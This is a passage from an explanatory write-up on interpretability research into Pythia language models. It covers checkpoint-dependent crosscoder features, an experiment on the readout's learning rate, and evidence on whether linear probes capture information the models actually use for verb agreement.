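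Comparing readouts also revealed a problem with the released Pythia-1B checkpoint from step 116,000. Hidden states from step 47,000 gave a loss of 5.55 with that checkpoint's readout, compared with 2.50 with the readout from step 102,000 and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. The 160M model has no such spike. Anyone who finds a sudden late change in Pythia-1B should check that it doesn't depend on step 116,000 alone.

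### Leaving out the early checkpoints

In the main crosscoder for Pythia-1B, 24 percent of the features were strong near the start of training and then faded. To see how much this depended on the save schedule, the researchers trained another crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of the same model, starting at step 256. The share of these features fell to 0.02 percent.

Leaving out the early checkpoints changed which features the crosscoder learned, as well as cutting off the start of each curve. When the team kept the original crosscoder but ignored everything before step 256, about 25 percent of its features still counted as early-decaying. In the new crosscoder, trained without those checkpoints, 91 percent of features were strongest at the first available checkpoint and never fell below half that strength. A researcher with only the later checkpoints would have concluded that nearly all of the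 readout's features lasted.

Ge and colleagues saw no such effect when they dropped every second checkpoint from their crosscoder on activations. Missing early checkpoints also affect comparisons between models. Few of OLMo-2's features decay early, unlike Pythia's. This may be because OLMo-2's first available checkpoint after initialization is from step 150, rather than because the two models learn differently.

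It is less clear what the early-decaying features represent. The researchers suggest that these features may reflect an early stage when the model predicts tokens mainly by their frequency. But nine of the original 32 checkpoints come from before step 256, and the learning rate starts near zero, so most of those nine readouts are probably close to the random initial one. The crosscoder may have used many features just to rebuild those random weights. The share of early-decaying features also depends on the crosscoder's settings, ranging from 7 to 46 percent for Pythia-160M, so the drop is more informative than the 24 percent.

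### Training the readout faster

If the readout affects the dates, changing how fast it learns should change them. To test this, the team trained small models with 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. The runs in the table started from the same weights, used the same text in the same order and differed only in the readout's learning rate. The median peak is the step by which half of the readout's features had reached their greatest strength.

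| Readout learning rate | Median feature peak | Loss at step 128, compared with the normal rate | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | Step 128 | +0.88 | 3.41 |
| Normal | Step 64 | 0 | 3.38 |
| Four times normal | Step 32 | −1.20 | 3.37 |

A faster readout developed earlier, and the model's outputs caught up with the probe sooner. In this experiment, the probe predicted how common the next token was, not a grammatical property. The gap between them closed by step 1,024 with the normal and fast readouts, and by step 2,048 with the slow one. In a fourth run, the researchers halved the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises to its maximum, but the median peak stayed at step 64.

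All four models finished with losses within 0.06 of one another. At step 128, however, the fastest and slowest models' losses differed by 2.08, which means the fastest model typically gave the correct token eight times the probability that the slowest did. A team comparing two training methods at that point could easily choose the one with the faster readout, even though its advantage would almost disappear by the end of training.

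This is the best evidence that the readout helps to determine the dates, because the researchers changed the readout during training. The experiment is small, with one run per setting. Each shift in the table is exactly one checkpoint, and because the saved steps mostly double, the true shifts could be larger or smaller than a factor of two. The readout contains 42 percent of the weights in these models but only about 10 percent in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. Changing the readout also changes the gradients that reach the earlier layers, so the hidden states developed differently in each run.

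### Does the model use what a probe can read?

At step 512, the Pythia models chose between the verb forms no better than chance, so they weren't yet successfully using whatever the probe found about the subject for that choice. They might have used it to predict other words, or not used it at all. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property of interest, such as how common a word is rather than its part of speech.

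The way researchers train a probe affects this risk. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. If the activations vary independently along a set of directions, the probe gives each direction the weight

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose a direction that the model uses has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2, while an unused one has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe relies mainly on the unused direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.48 and 0.01.

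The same thing happened in Llama-2-7B. The probe without a penalty predicted birth years most accurately on its training data. But when Emneby and colleagues took one person's value along the probe's direction and gave it to another person, the model's answers came no closer to the first person's decade of birth. With a suitable penalty, the same edit roughly halved the error. The probes in *Learning to Read Out* used a penalty or a similar correction, which should reduce the problem but doesn't prove that the model uses their directions.

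The type of probe matters a lot in Pythia. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) edited activations along different directions and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other answer. Averaged over 29 language tasks, the effect in Pythia-1B was 3.66 for an ordinary linear probe, 0.29 for linear discriminant analysis and 0.03 for a random direction. A direction trained to change the answer had an effect of 10.74, but this method can also teach a model arbitrary answers, and after a correction for that, the ordinary probe did better. The probe accuracies in the table of verb tasks come from a corrected version of linear discriminant analysis. They are good evidence that the states contain the information, but the probe's direction may not be the one the model uses.

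Grammatical number is one of the clearest cases of a model using information that a probe can read. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found eight directions in BERT that separate singular from plural subjects, and pushed the activations to the opposite side along them. BERT chose the right verb form 91.7 percent of the time before this change and the wrong one 84.6 percent of the time after it. Applying the same edit to words other than nouns and verbs did not harm BERT's predictions of those words, so the directions seem to be specific to number.

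Other studies show that this result doesn't hold for every property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed several kinds of linguistic information from a model and found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model relied on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found an overlap of only about 12 percent between the features that a truthfulness probe relied on and those that most affected a model's answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the reverse in image models, which relied on activations from which a probe could barely read the number of objects. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information or ignores it.

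*Learning to Read Out* gives direct evidence that Pythia 1B was using information about grammatical number by step 1,000. The paper identified eight features that accounted for most of the final readout's preference between "is" and "are". Removing the corresponding directions from the model's hidden states at step 1,000 took away at most 1 percent of each state's length, but accuracy with the model's own readout fell from 78 percent to 50 percent, the level of guessing.

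The same test can't work at step 512, because accuracy is already at 50 percent. A forked run could test whether the early information matters for later learning. Researchers would restart training from step 512, remove the directions that encode number during the next few hundred steps, and check whether the model learned to choose the right verb later than an unchanged copy did.
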